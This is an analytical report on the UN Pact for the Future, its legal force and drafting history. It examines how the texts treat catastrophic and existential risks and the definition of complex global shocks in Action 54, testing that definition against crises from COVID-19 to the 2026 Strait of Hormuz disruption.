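# Global shocks, foresight and catastrophic risk in the Pact for the Future

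## What the Summit of the Future adopted and what legal force it has

The Summit of the Future was a meeting of heads of state and government at United Nations Headquarters in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. On the first morning, the UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad programme for reforming international cooperation. The Pact has two annexes, the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital technology outside the military field, and the Declaration on Future Generations. The three texts form a single resolution, 79/1. Most of the resolution concerns development, finance, human rights and the reform of UN bodies. But the leaders wrote of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" in its second paragraph, and provisions across the three texts deal with nuclear war, biological weapons, artificial intelligence,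 outer space and shocks that strike many countries at once.

In the official edition, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), the Pact has an introduction, five chapters and 56 numbered actions. Twelve of the actions concern sustainable development and its financing, fifteen peace and security, six science, technology and digital cooperation, four youth and future generations, and nineteen global governance. Each action has a heading that begins "We will", a paragraph of explanation and one or more lettered commitments, so "Action 54(a)" means the first lettered item under the fifty-fourth heading. The Compact has five objectives, the last of them on artificial intelligence. The Declaration sets out ten principles, thirteen commitments and nine paragraphs of actions, all in numbered paragraphs. In *About the Pact*, the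 United Nations counts 363 commitments across the three texts and assigns 261 of them to member states.

### From Our Common Agenda to the final draft

The negotiations grew out of the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary in September 2020, when governments issued a declaration with twelve commitments, including one to "be prepared". Secretary-General António Guterres responded in 2021 with the report *Our Common Agenda*. Many of the Pact's ideas first appeared there, according to a policy brief by IISD (2025), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Guterres developed these ideas in eleven policy briefs between March and September 2023, including one on future generations, one on an "emergency platform" for global shocks and one on outer space. Consultations on the Pact opened in November 2023, led by the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact,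 and Jamaica and the Netherlands led those on the Declaration. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) is dated 26 January 2024. Four revisions followed under the same title: Rev.1 in the months after January, Rev.2 on 17 July, Rev.3 later in the summer and Rev.4 on 13 September. The last version before the summit was *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the draft resolution of 20 September from the President of the UN General Assembly, whose introduction still gave the number of actions as fifty-eight.

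The zero draft already had the five chapters, but with bracketed topic headings where the adopted text has numbered actions. It also provided for an earlier review, by the end of the General Assembly's eightieth session in 2026. Under the adopted text, heads of state and government are to review the Pact at the start of the eighty-third session in 2028.

### The adoption on 22 September

The 2022 resolution setting the summit's terms required an outcome "agreed in advance by consensus", but adoption was still in doubt on the morning of the summit. ABC News reported in *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* that Guterres had prepared three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear.

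According to the verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, complained that delegations had never negotiated the text paragraph by paragraph. He proposed an amendment adding language on non-interference in states' internal affairs, the intergovernmental nature of UN decisions and avoiding duplicated work. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion, and Venezuela and Belarus spoke against it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's, so the Assembly never voted on the amendment itself. The President then asked whether he could take it that members wished to adopt the draft resolution, and declared it adopted without a vote.

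Press accounts often confuse these two steps. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts Pact for the Future* (2024) reports 143 to 7 as the vote on the Pact, while the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) records it as a vote on the amendment. The UN's news service, United Nations (2024), reported that the Pact was adopted by consensus, which in UN usage means that no state pressed for a vote. A government can allow a text to be adopted this way and still object to parts of it, as Russia did.

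### What a resolution binds, and whom

The Pact is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, although the UN describes it as a landmark agreement. States take on treaty obligations by consent, usually through signature and ratification. They do not ratify Assembly resolutions, which are generally recommendations when addressed to governments. *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1987), by a commission of the Institute of International Law, notes that the UN Charter does not let the Assembly legislate for states in their dealings with one another. It concludes that a "declaration" has the same legal status as any other resolution, although the form may give its contents more emphasis. The same reasoning covers a "pact" or a "compact". A government that ignores Action 25, on nuclear weapons, therefore does not breach any legal duty created by that action.

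A state that acts against the Pact may break a duty that already existed. The commission noted that a treaty rule remains just as binding on the parties when the Assembly repeats it in a resolution. This matters for extreme risk because several of the Pact's provisions on it rely on treaties. Action 26 relies on the Biological Weapons Convention, and Actions 27 and 56 rely on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The binding obligations in these fields come from those treaties, for the states that have joined them.

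Resolutions can also influence law more slowly. Courts and governments may treat them as evidence of what states accept as customary law, and a resolution can identify the subject of a future treaty without committing states to particular terms. Action 27(b) does the latter for lethal autonomous weapons, on which governments agree to pursue talks "with the aim to develop an instrument, without prejudging its nature". To judge what a given resolution contributes, the commission looked at its wording, the intentions of states, the breadth of support and any follow-up procedure, among other things. The Pact's wording makes it a weak source of law, since much of it states aims rather than rules of conduct. As follow-up, governments will review their own progress at high-level meetings on the Compact in 2027 and on the Declaration and the Pact itself in 2028.

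Support for the Pact is harder to assess. The commission considers that adoption by consensus adds to a resolution's authority, but that a reservation limits how far the reserving state has approved it. Vershinin announced that if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the text and on the Compact, especially on disarmament, the role of non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office. He also called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that". Russia holds one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so support for the disarmament actions is weaker than the absence of a vote suggests.

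The Assembly has real authority inside the UN. Under Article 98 of the Charter, the Secretary-General must perform the functions that the Assembly entrusts to him, and under Article 17 the Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among member states. A request to the Secretary-General is therefore an instruction, and the Secretariat (the UN's staff) treats it as one. Before the Assembly adopted the Pact, a Secretariat official read out which of its requests would need money. A first group, which would cost between $1.5 million and $1.8 million in 2025, included Action 33(a), under which the Secretary-General is to strengthen the UN's capacities in science, planning and foresight. The official could not estimate the cost of the Compact's scientific panel and global dialogue on artificial intelligence, because governments had not yet decided how either would work. The statement did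 not mention Action 54, on global shocks.

An instruction from the General Assembly does not guarantee the money to carry it out. Guterres later asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact in 2025. The Assembly's budget committee approved $2.9 million, IISD reports.

### How to read the verbs

How much a provision requires depends on who has to act and which verb describes the action. The texts do not officially rank these verbs, so the rough scale below is based on the Assembly's powers and ordinary usage.

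"Decide to" is strongest where the Assembly can act on its own. In paragraph 32(b) of the Declaration, governments decide to convene a high-level meeting on future generations during the eighty-third session, which the Assembly can hold without anyone else's agreement. The same words introduce most of the lists in the Pact, where the strength of the commitment depends on the next verb. Under Action 25(a), governments decide to "recommit to the goal of the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which restates an aim without setting a date or a first step.

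The drafters usually used "request" for the Secretary-General and UN bodies, and these requests tend to produce something an outsider can check. In Action 53(a), governments request an independent expert group on measures of progress beyond gross domestic product, and Guterres has since appointed one. The drafters used "invite", "urge" or "call on" for institutions that the Assembly cannot instruct. In Action 50(b), for example, governments invite the International Monetary Fund to review how the world handles sovereign debt, an invitation the Fund was free to decline.

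When governments "encourage" something, they express support but leave the decision to someone else. In Action 56, they encourage the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space to consult further on holding a fourth UN space conference in 2027. The committee is a subsidiary of the General Assembly, so they could have requested these consultations instead of only encouraging them.

In paragraph 32(a) of the Declaration, governments "take note of" Guterres's proposal to appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations, which means they acknowledge the proposal without endorsing it. In *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (decision 55/488 of 7 September 2001), the UN General Assembly reiterated that both terms are neutral, signaling neither approval nor disapproval.

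"Consider" ranks lowest because thinking about a matter is enough to satisfy it. The most important example for extreme risk is Action 54(a), the Pact's only lettered commitment on complex global shocks, where Guterres had hoped for an Emergency Platform. In it, governments request the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". "Request" is an instruction, but "consider" lets the Secretary-General comply without changing anything, and the qualifying phrases rule out new powers.

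The wording around the verbs also affects how much a commitment requires. "Continue to", as in the Action 27(d) commitment to keep assessing the risks of military artificial intelligence, refers to work already under way. "As appropriate" and "upon request" leave room to do nothing. Whether the stronger verbs together give the UN a new mandate on extreme risks depends on what it could already do in each field.

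The provisions that bear on such risks sit in eight places.

| Provision | Part of the texts | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Action 25 | Pact, peace and security | Nuclear disarmament and the prevention of nuclear war |
| Action 26 | Pact, peace and security | Disarmament obligations, including those on biological and chemical weapons, and biological risks |
| Action 27 | Pact, peace and security | New technologies and security: weapons in space, autonomous weapons, military artificial intelligence |
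| Action 33 | Pact, science and technology | The UN's role in scientific cooperation, including its capacity for foresight |
| Action 54 | Pact, global governance | The international response to complex global shocks |
| Action 56 | Pact, global governance | Peaceful uses of outer space, including traffic, debris and resources |
| Objective 5 | Compact | International governance of artificial intelligence outside the military field |
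| Paragraphs 24 to 32 | Declaration | Foresight, risk analysis, preparedness for global shocks and the UN's work for future generations |

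## How the texts speak of catastrophic and existential risk

These eight provisions follow an opening that warns of "catastrophic and existential risks". Researchers who study extreme risks define both terms fairly precisely, but the UN has used them much more loosely.

### What researchers mean by the two terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the modern concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining it as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires a minimum number of deaths, but the loss must be permanent. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore qualify even if few people died, while a war that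 killed nine people in ten would not if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category, and some definitions of it do include numerical thresholds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), left the boundary deliberately vague. They considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too small to qualify, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses large enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, now some 800 million people. Luke Kemp and colleagues, in *Climate Endgame* (2022), raised it to the loss of a quarter of the population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

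The choice of threshold changes which events count as catastrophic. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That meets Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold, but it is about 0.2 per cent of humanity, far below the other two thresholds.

The UN ordinarily defines disaster risk as the potential loss of life, injury or damage to assets in a community or society over a given period, depending on the hazard, how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how well they can cope. The definition sets no minimum size. Planners can often estimate this risk from records of past floods or earthquakes, and an affected country can usually expect help from others. A global catastrophe may have no comparable event on record and could leave few countries able to help, and recovery from an existential catastrophe would be impossible.

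Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the word "potential" in the philosophers' definition brings in a contested view of what humanity ought to become. That would be a serious obstacle in a text that 193 governments have to agree on, but a definition can avoid it. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defined global catastrophic risk, without a numerical threshold, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide.

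### From the zero draft to the adopted sentence

The Pact referred to catastrophic and existential risks from its first version, the zero draft of January 2024. The second paragraph of that draft began with "a moment of acute global peril", listed causes of suffering from poverty to terrorism, and then stated that humanity faces "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks".

Rev.1, the United Nations draft of 14 May, lacked the phrase because it had no opening paragraphs. Leendertse and Gertze (2024), the two ambassadors leading the talks, told delegations in *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* that they would negotiate the opening once the content of the five chapters was clearer. The word "existential" did appear in the draft's chapter on peace and security, which described mounting security threats in every domain from land to cyberspace and added that some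 of them "pose an existential threat to humanity".

Two months later, in Rev.2, the United Nations restored the opening, which now referred to "a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks". The next sentence warned that the world risked "tipping irreversibly into a future of persistent crisis and breakdown". Rev.3 went to delegations on 27 August with a covering letter, the United Nations' *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024). By Rev.4, nine days before the summit, the text included the sentence that leaders later adopted, which warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make".

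Dropping "potentially" made the sentence sound firmer but changed little, since a risk is potential by definition. The Pact gives no evidence that the risks are "rising". The new clause about human choices has more substance, and it agrees with the research. Ord roughly estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, nearly all of it from human activity, and the chance from natural causes at about one in 10,000. The drafters also removed "irreversibly", the word closest to the researchers' test, from the following sentence, which now warns of a long crisis from which the world might still recover.

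The last disputes did not concern the sentence on existential risks. According to Global Policy Forum (2024), a group that monitors the UN, Pakistan objected to three other paragraphs of a further draft, Rev.5, on behalf of sixteen countries including China and Russia. One of the three concerned common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that all states must protect the environment but richer ones owe more. The adopted text names that principle explicitly, whereas Rev.4 had only reaffirmed the 1992 Rio Declaration and all its principles.

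### Where the words occur in the adopted text

The word "existential" appears twice in the resolution and its annexes, "catastrophic" once and "extinction" never. Two of these three uses are in the opening. The third is in the introduction to the chapter on peace and security, where leaders express concern that nuclear war is becoming more likely and "could pose an existential threat to humanity". Rev.1 had not specified which security threats might be existential, while the adopted text mentions only nuclear war.

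Similar ideas appear elsewhere in other words. In the chapter on global governance, leaders refer to challenges "some of which could overwhelm and threaten all of humanity". In the Compact, they recognize that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". All of these passages are explanatory paragraphs. No lettered commitment in the Pact uses either term, and none of the three texts defines them. Agreement on a definition was possible where one was needed, since Action 54 defines a complex global shock.

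The omission is most surprising in the Declaration on Future Generations, which never raises the possibility that a catastrophe might prevent future generations from existing. Its preamble describes them as those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", which takes their future existence for granted. The guiding principles deal with poverty, equality, the environment and other conditions of their lives.

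The Pact also ranks the world's problems, in an order that most researchers on existential risk would not choose. Leaders call poverty "the greatest global challenge" and climate change "one of the greatest challenges of our time". Poverty is the more immediate concern for most governments in the Assembly, and the Pact's main reference point is the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan. But the ranking makes it hard to read the second paragraph as a statement of priorities. A government that wanted the UN to give more attention to engineered pandemics could quote the phrase in support, but could not show from the text that the phrase covers them or obliges anyone to act on the risks it covers.

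### How Guterres uses "existential"

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres called for an effort to better define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but said the world could not wait for agreed definitions before acting. The same report framed the future as a choice between breakdown and breakthrough. The Pact's opening repeats both words but does not mention the work on definitions.

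In speeches, Guterres has used "existential" mainly to convey urgency. In September 2018 he called climate change a direct existential threat. In June 2023 he cited scientists and experts who had described AI as an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. By September 2026, in his last months in office, he was calling AI an existential threat himself. *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (Global Issues, 2026), a UN News report, quotes him naming "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. The next day he gave the Associated Press the same list, speaking of "at least three" such problems and describing inequality as a growing driver of instability and conflict (Lederer, 2026, *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks*).

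Only part of this list fits the researchers' definition. Runaway AI fits best, and it is the largest single risk in Ord's estimates, at about one in ten over the next century. Ord also counts climate change as an existential risk, but puts it at about one in 1,000. Climate change is existential in a more literal sense for low-lying island states, which could lose their territory, but that loss would not threaten humanity as a whole.

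Inequality is the hardest to classify as an existential risk. It causes enormous harm, but it is difficult to see how it could by itself end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The reason Guterres gave to the Associated Press better fits what Ord calls an existential risk factor, which makes existential catastrophes more likely without being one. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Inequality would also be a risk factor if it made such a war more likely or made governments less able to cooperate on AI.

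Guterres's list, given two years after the summit, does not include nuclear war, the only hazard that the Pact calls existential. The Pact does not apply the word to AI, climate change or inequality, which he named. His phrase "at least three" leaves room for more, however, and he has warned about nuclear weapons many times.

### Which hazards the texts name and which they omit

Without a definition, the best guide to what governments had in mind is the list of hazards they chose to mention.

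| Hazard | Treatment in the three texts |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Named in Action 25 and called existential in the introduction to its chapter |
| Biological agents | Named in Action 26, whether the release is natural, accidental or deliberate; the word "pandemic" does not occur |
| Artificial intelligence | Military uses in Action 27, other uses in Objective 5 of the Compact; no mention of systems escaping human control |
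| Climate change | Named throughout, chiefly in Action 9; no mention of tipping points |
| Loss of biodiversity and ecosystems | Named in Action 10 |
| Weapons and debris in space | Named in Actions 27 and 56 |
| Global economic shocks | Named in Action 51 |
| Hunger and famine | Named in Actions 3 and 15; no mention of a sudden worldwide loss of food supply |
| Very large volcanic eruptions | Not mentioned |
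| Asteroid and comet impacts | Not mentioned |
| Solar storms | Not mentioned |

Of these, the Pact treats climate change in the most detail. Action 9 has eleven lettered items, most of which restate the Paris Agreement of 2015 or the outcome of the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai. Governments reaffirm the goal of holding warming well below 2 degrees Celsius and trying to limit it to 1.5 degrees. They call for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, a tripling of renewable energy capacity by 2030 and net zero emissions by 2050, with each country deciding its own contribution. They also commit to covering everyone on Earth with early warning systems by 2027.

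The language on climate became milder during the negotiations. The zero draft included a commitment to set a deadline for ending fossil fuel subsidies. The adopted text calls only for phasing out "inefficient" subsidies that do not address energy poverty or just transitions "as soon as possible". The zero draft also described people alive today as possibly the last generation with "a chance of saving the planet", a line based on the 2030 Agenda. The adopted Pact omits this line, along with a separate action on climate and security that was still in Rev.2. Rev.2 also described the risks that climate change and other environmental problems pose to the natural environment and to development as "immense", which was changed to "serious" from Rev.4 onwards.

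The Pact does not cover the extreme end of climate risk. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as a large ice sheet, keeps changing on its own, often irreversibly on a human timescale. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues concluded in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022) that several such thresholds could be crossed within the range of the Paris goals. The Pact uses the word "tipping" only as a metaphor, in its second paragraph. Meeting the temperature goal would reduce the danger, but the Pact contains nothing specific on detecting an approaching tipping point or coping after one is passed.

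How much the other omissions matter depends on the hazard. Leaving out asteroids is the easiest to excuse, because Ord puts the existential risk from them at about one in a million over the next century and the UN already supports an International Asteroid Warning Network. Large eruptions are much more likely. In *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022), Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about one in six. The last one, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, cooled the northern hemisphere enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following year. Such an eruption would almost certainly not be existential, but it could well be catastrophic. A severe solar storm could damage satellites and power grids across several continents. In Action 56 governments note their "expanding reliance on outer space systems", but they single out only traffic,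 debris and resources for possible new rules.

Several of these hazards expose the same gap on food. A very large eruption, a major asteroid impact or a nuclear war could put enough dust or soot into the upper atmosphere to reduce sunlight and cut harvests in many regions at once. Action 3 offers emergency supplies, support for farming and open trade routes. These measures work when one region is short of food and others have a surplus, but they would help much less if the main exporting countries lost their harvests in the same year.

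General provisions on disasters cover some of these risks. The early warning systems in Action 9 are meant to be "multi-hazard", and in the Declaration governments promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks". The US Congress was more specific in its 2022 act, which listed threats for officials to assess, including supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, and sudden and severe changes to the climate. None of these three appears in the Pact or its annexes.

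## What counts as a complex global shock

Governments did not define "catastrophic" or "existential" risk in the Pact for the Future, but in Action 54 they did define the "complex global shocks" that they want the UN to handle better. To count as one, an event must do severe harm to "a significant proportion of countries and the global population", affect several sectors, and need a response from the whole of government and the whole of society. Governments add that shocks fall hardest on the poorest people and usually do great harm to development, but these are descriptions rather than further conditions.

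### The conditions in Action 54

The Pact's definition requires severe consequences, which could be deaths, lost income, environmental damage or the failure of essential services, but it sets no minimum amount or duration for any of them. The UN scholar Peter J. Hoffman reports in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) that Guterres deliberately avoided numerical criteria, arguing that such data could mislead. Others wanted fixed metrics to keep politics out of the decision. A threshold based on deaths could easily have missed the price crisis of 2022, which did much of its damage through poverty. But without a threshold, a government that dislikes the label can always argue that a crisis is not severe enough.

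The wording on how far a shock must reach changed during the negotiations. The United Nations zero draft had no definition and referred only to a shock with an impact on "multiple regions of the world". Rev.1 required effects on a significant share of the world's population, and the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Rev.2* (2024) added a significant share of countries. Because the Pact joins the two with "and", a shock apparently has to reach a significant share of both. A famine confined to India and China would therefore not clearly qualify, however severe, because it could affect more than a third of humanity but only two of the UN's 193 members. The same is true of a disaster that struck every small island state, which would affect almost a fifth of the members but only about one per cent of the world's people.

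Hoffman describes a complaint from the Global South that an event can qualify as a complex global shock only if it harms rich states. The wording of the definition does not require this. The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, has 134 members and about four-fifths of the world's population, so a shock confined to them could meet the condition on reach. The complaint is stronger in practice, because somebody has to decide that an event counts and rich governments control most of the money for a response.

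The condition on sectors excludes very little, since almost any large disaster affects health, transport and the economy together, and the Pact does not define a sector. The need for a whole-of-government, whole-of-society response is stricter, because it rules out crises that one ministry or specialized agency could manage. But governments that agree about the damage may still disagree about whether it requires such a response. Earlier drafts also called for a "multistakeholder" response. According to Hoffman, some governments saw this term as favouring companies and organisations with ties to the Global North. The United Nations draft of 13 September no longer included it.

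A complex global shock also has to be an event. Slow processes such as climate change, the loss of species and the build-up of unpayable debt don't count, because they have no clear beginning that anyone could respond to, though they may do more harm than any single event. The definition would cover a heatwave that ruined harvests on several continents, but not the warming that made it more likely.

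### The rule on armed conflict

Rev.3 added that an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock" but could, in some cases, "lead to impacts across multiple sectors". The most natural reading is that those impacts would then count as a shock, though the text does not state this. A worldwide food shortage caused by a conflict could therefore qualify, even though the fighting itself does not, however many people it kills.

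Hoffman links the sentence to concerns about when the UN could set up an emergency platform, the response mechanism Guterres had proposed. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council has primary responsibility for peace and security, and its five permanent members can veto its decisions. A definition that included wars would have given the Secretary-General another way to respond to conflicts on which the Council had deadlocked. Rev.2 had tried to prevent this by explicitly protecting the Council's role. The adopted action refers only to the UN's "principal organs", which include the Council, and otherwise relies on the sentence about conflict to protect that role.

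The rule leaves out some of the world's worst emergencies. When Hoffman wrote in September 2024, 25 million people in Sudan needed aid and 11 million had fled their homes within the country. Hoffman suggests that the wars in Sudan, Myanmar, Yemen and Gaza may be too geographically confined to count as complex global shocks. They would probably fail the condition on reach even without the sentence on conflict, so that sentence matters most for wars that disrupt the world economy.

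### The definition and four factors in the 2023 policy brief

Guterres had proposed a shorter definition in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (March 2023). It covered an event that has severely disruptive consequences for a large share of the world's population and leads to "secondary impacts across multiple sectors". Governments dropped "secondary" in the Pact, so an event can also qualify if it damages several sectors directly, such as a solar storm that disables satellites and power grids together.

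Guterres gave two examples from this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022. He also listed seven kinds of event that could cause another shock:

- large climatic or environmental events
- pandemics with cascading secondary effects
- the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent
- disruptions to global flows of goods, people or finance
- large-scale attacks in cyberspace or the loss of digital connectivity
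- major events in outer space that disrupt critical systems on Earth
- unforeseen "black swan" events

The list doesn't mention war or artificial intelligence, though its last item could cover almost anything. Governments included no such list in Action 54, which keeps the definition open to new hazards.

The brief set out four factors for deciding whether to convene an emergency platform. Severity covered the number of people harmed, the effect on global economic indicators and the scale of environmental damage. Reach was the number of people, countries or regions affected, and complexity was how much a crisis called for cooperation across sectors and institutions. The fourth factor was whether existing mechanisms could cope, or whether a platform could give them useful political support.

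Hoffman presents all four as tests of whether a crisis is a complex global shock, but the brief uses them to guide a decision about how to respond. An event could meet the definition without needing a new mechanism. Severity, reach and complexity have counterparts in Action 54, but the adequacy of existing mechanisms does not. Governments raised that concern in their request to the Secretary-General instead, where they insisted that any new approach should not duplicate the work of bodies that already handle emergencies.

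The brief also specified that the Secretary-General would decide, after consulting the President of the General Assembly, the President of the Security Council where appropriate, the national authorities concerned and the relevant agencies. Action 54 does not assign this decision to anyone, and calling an event a complex global shock has no legal effect. The meaning of the term was still under discussion after the summit. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a progress web page, lists a completed staff paper with "conceptual definitions", due in June 2025, and consultations with governments planned for the end of that year.

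### How a shock differs from other emergencies

International bodies already use several other categories, each with its own test.

| Category | What brings an event or danger into it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complex global shock (Action 54) | Severe effects on many countries, people and sectors | The Pact names nobody |
| Disaster (Sendai Framework) | Serious disruption of a community or society, at any scale, by a hazard other than armed conflict | Chiefly the affected government |
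| Humanitarian emergency | Urgent needs that local authorities cannot or will not meet, whatever the cause | The affected government and the UN's aid coordinators |
| Threat to the peace (UN Charter, Article 39) | A finding by the Security Council; the Charter has no definition | The Council, by nine votes and without a veto |
| Systemic shock (Action 51) | No definition; the provision concerns economic and financial crises | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and its member governments |
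| Global catastrophic risk | The possibility of very great harm worldwide | No UN body |

The Sendai Framework is a 2015 agreement on reducing the risk of disasters. It covers prevention and recovery as well as response, and its definition of a disaster can include a flood in a single valley. Most complex global shocks with natural causes would begin as disasters in this sense in one or more countries. Humanitarian emergencies include wars, and aid workers have long used the similar term "complex emergency" for a crisis in which authority in a country or region has broken down because of conflict. But a complex global shock has to be worldwide and cannot consist of a conflict alone.

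A finding of a threat to the peace has the greatest legal effect, because it allows the Security Council to impose sanctions or authorize force. The category can overlap with the others. In 2014, for example, the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The outbreak was also a humanitarian emergency, but it never reached a large share of the world's countries.

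Action 51 covers a narrower range of "systemic shocks" but offers a more specific remedy. It deals mainly with special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF issues to its members, who can exchange it for hard currency. Governments encourage the IMF to "consider the feasibility of expediting issuances" in future crises, and call on countries that can afford it to pass some of their 2021 allocation on to poorer ones. Rev.2 was firmer, calling on the IMF to explore ways of making rapid issuances. The IMF's $650 billion allocation in 2021 came about seventeen months after the World Health Organization (WHO) first described COVID-19 as a pandemic. A new allocation needs 85 per cent of the IMF's votes, so the United States can block it alone.

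Global catastrophic risk is the possibility of a catastrophe, whereas a complex global shock is an event. COVID-19 was a complex global shock but fell short of most researchers' thresholds for a catastrophe. An event that destroyed most governments would meet the definition's conditions on severity and reach, but would leave few institutions able to mount the response the definition assumes.

The difference also affects what governments have promised. In the 2023 brief, Guterres invited governments to recognize the need for "efforts to reduce risks and prevent shocks", but Action 54 deals only with responding to shocks. The Secretary-General could carry it out fully without making an engineered pandemic any less likely. Prevention depends on other provisions, such as those on nuclear and biological weapons.

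### Testing the definition on past and present crises

COVID-19 is the clearest case, since it affected every country and almost every part of life, but the definition would have been little use at the start. When WHO declared an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, there were fewer than 10,000 confirmed cases, nearly all in China, and the outbreak did not yet have severe consequences for a significant share of countries. Action 54 defines a shock by its consequences, so an event may qualify only after the best time to act has passed. WHO declares health emergencies under its own rules, but no equivalent body would decide whether an event is a complex global shock.

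The 2008 financial crisis also seems to qualify. It spread from banking to trade, jobs and public budgets, and in 2009 world output fell for the first time since the Second World War. Hoffman counts it among three episodes that shaped the concept. Guterres did not include it in his two examples, although he wrote of "at least two" shocks. Whether it counts depends on whether existing mechanisms were adequate. Central banks and the IMF had money and authority that the UN lacked, and the Group of 20 began holding meetings of national leaders. The same institutions would probably judge a similar crisis today.

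Whether the 2022 price crisis counts would depend on the rule on conflict. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would not count by itself, but the brief describes vicious cycles in food, energy and finance that affected more than a billion people. Guterres made the judgement himself when he convened a Global Crisis Response Group in April 2022, and the General Assembly welcomed the initiative the following month. The Secretary-General therefore already had enough authority to convene a group before the Pact, without an agreed definition.

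The wars of 2026 are a harder test of the same rule. The Middle East war that began in February closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Before then, about 34 per cent of the world's traded crude oil and 20 per cent of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait (Malawista, 2026). *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions*, by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, traces how more expensive oil, gas and fertilizer raise transport and farming costs, which then affect food prices and hunger. Shipping resumed around midyear, but Reuters' *UN warns vulnerable states still at risk* (2026) reported that food and fuel costs would remain a problem for 61 economies. By late August traffic had again fallen to very low levels, as UN News' *Global food supply has become 'collateral damage' in conflicts* (2026) reported, and fighting was also disrupting the Red Sea and the Black Sea.

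On 30 April, Guterres warned that if the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz lasted until midyear, it would push 32 million people into poverty and 45 million more into extreme hunger, and cut global growth from 3.4 to 2.5 per cent (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General António Guterres on the situation concerning the Strait of Hormuz*). If it lasted all year, growth would fall to 2 per cent and there could be a global recession. These were scenarios, but the disruption had already affected several sectors and continents. In a General Assembly debate transcribed by the United Nations, a speaker cited an energy emergency in the Philippines and reduced flights in New Zealand. There is a strong case for calling the economic crisis a complex global shock, but not for calling the wars behind it one. In October, Guterres made a similar distinction without using the Pact's terminology when he called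 the spread of economic harm far from the fighting an "El Nino of war" (Guangming Online, *UN chief calls for efforts to stop expanding conflicts*, 2026).

Guterres's statement of 30 April did not use the term "complex global shock" either. He had already set up a task force on the Strait of Hormuz in March, modelled partly on the earlier arrangement for Ukrainian grain exports, as UN News' *Middle East war* (2026) reported. By August the task force had a plan to register and verify ships carrying fertilizer, but Guterres acknowledged that this could start only if all the countries in the conflict agreed, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation on maritime shipping mechanism* (2026). The UN was still asking for permission later, according to AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*. A formal finding that the crisis was a complex global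 shock would not have removed the need for the countries' agreement.

### Testing it on hazards still to come

Whether a worldwide network failure counts as a complex global shock would depend on its severity. On 19 July 2024, two days after Rev.2 appeared, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries, so it met the conditions on reach and sectors, but most services recovered within days. A failure that halted payments and supply chains for weeks would be more likely to qualify. Companies and national cybersecurity agencies would be the first to know how long repairs might take, and no UN body has the task of declaring such an emergency.

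A severe solar storm might not affect enough of the world to count as a complex global shock. A storm in 1989 left about six million people in Quebec without electricity for nine hours, which was far too local to qualify. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated in 2013 that a storm as strong as the one in 1859 could cut power to between 20 and 40 million people in the United States, in some places for a year or more. Even the higher figure is about half of one per cent of humanity. Such a storm would qualify if it also disabled grids elsewhere or satellites on which much of the world relied. Space-weather centres could measure its strength, but the Secretary-General and governments would have to judge its effects.

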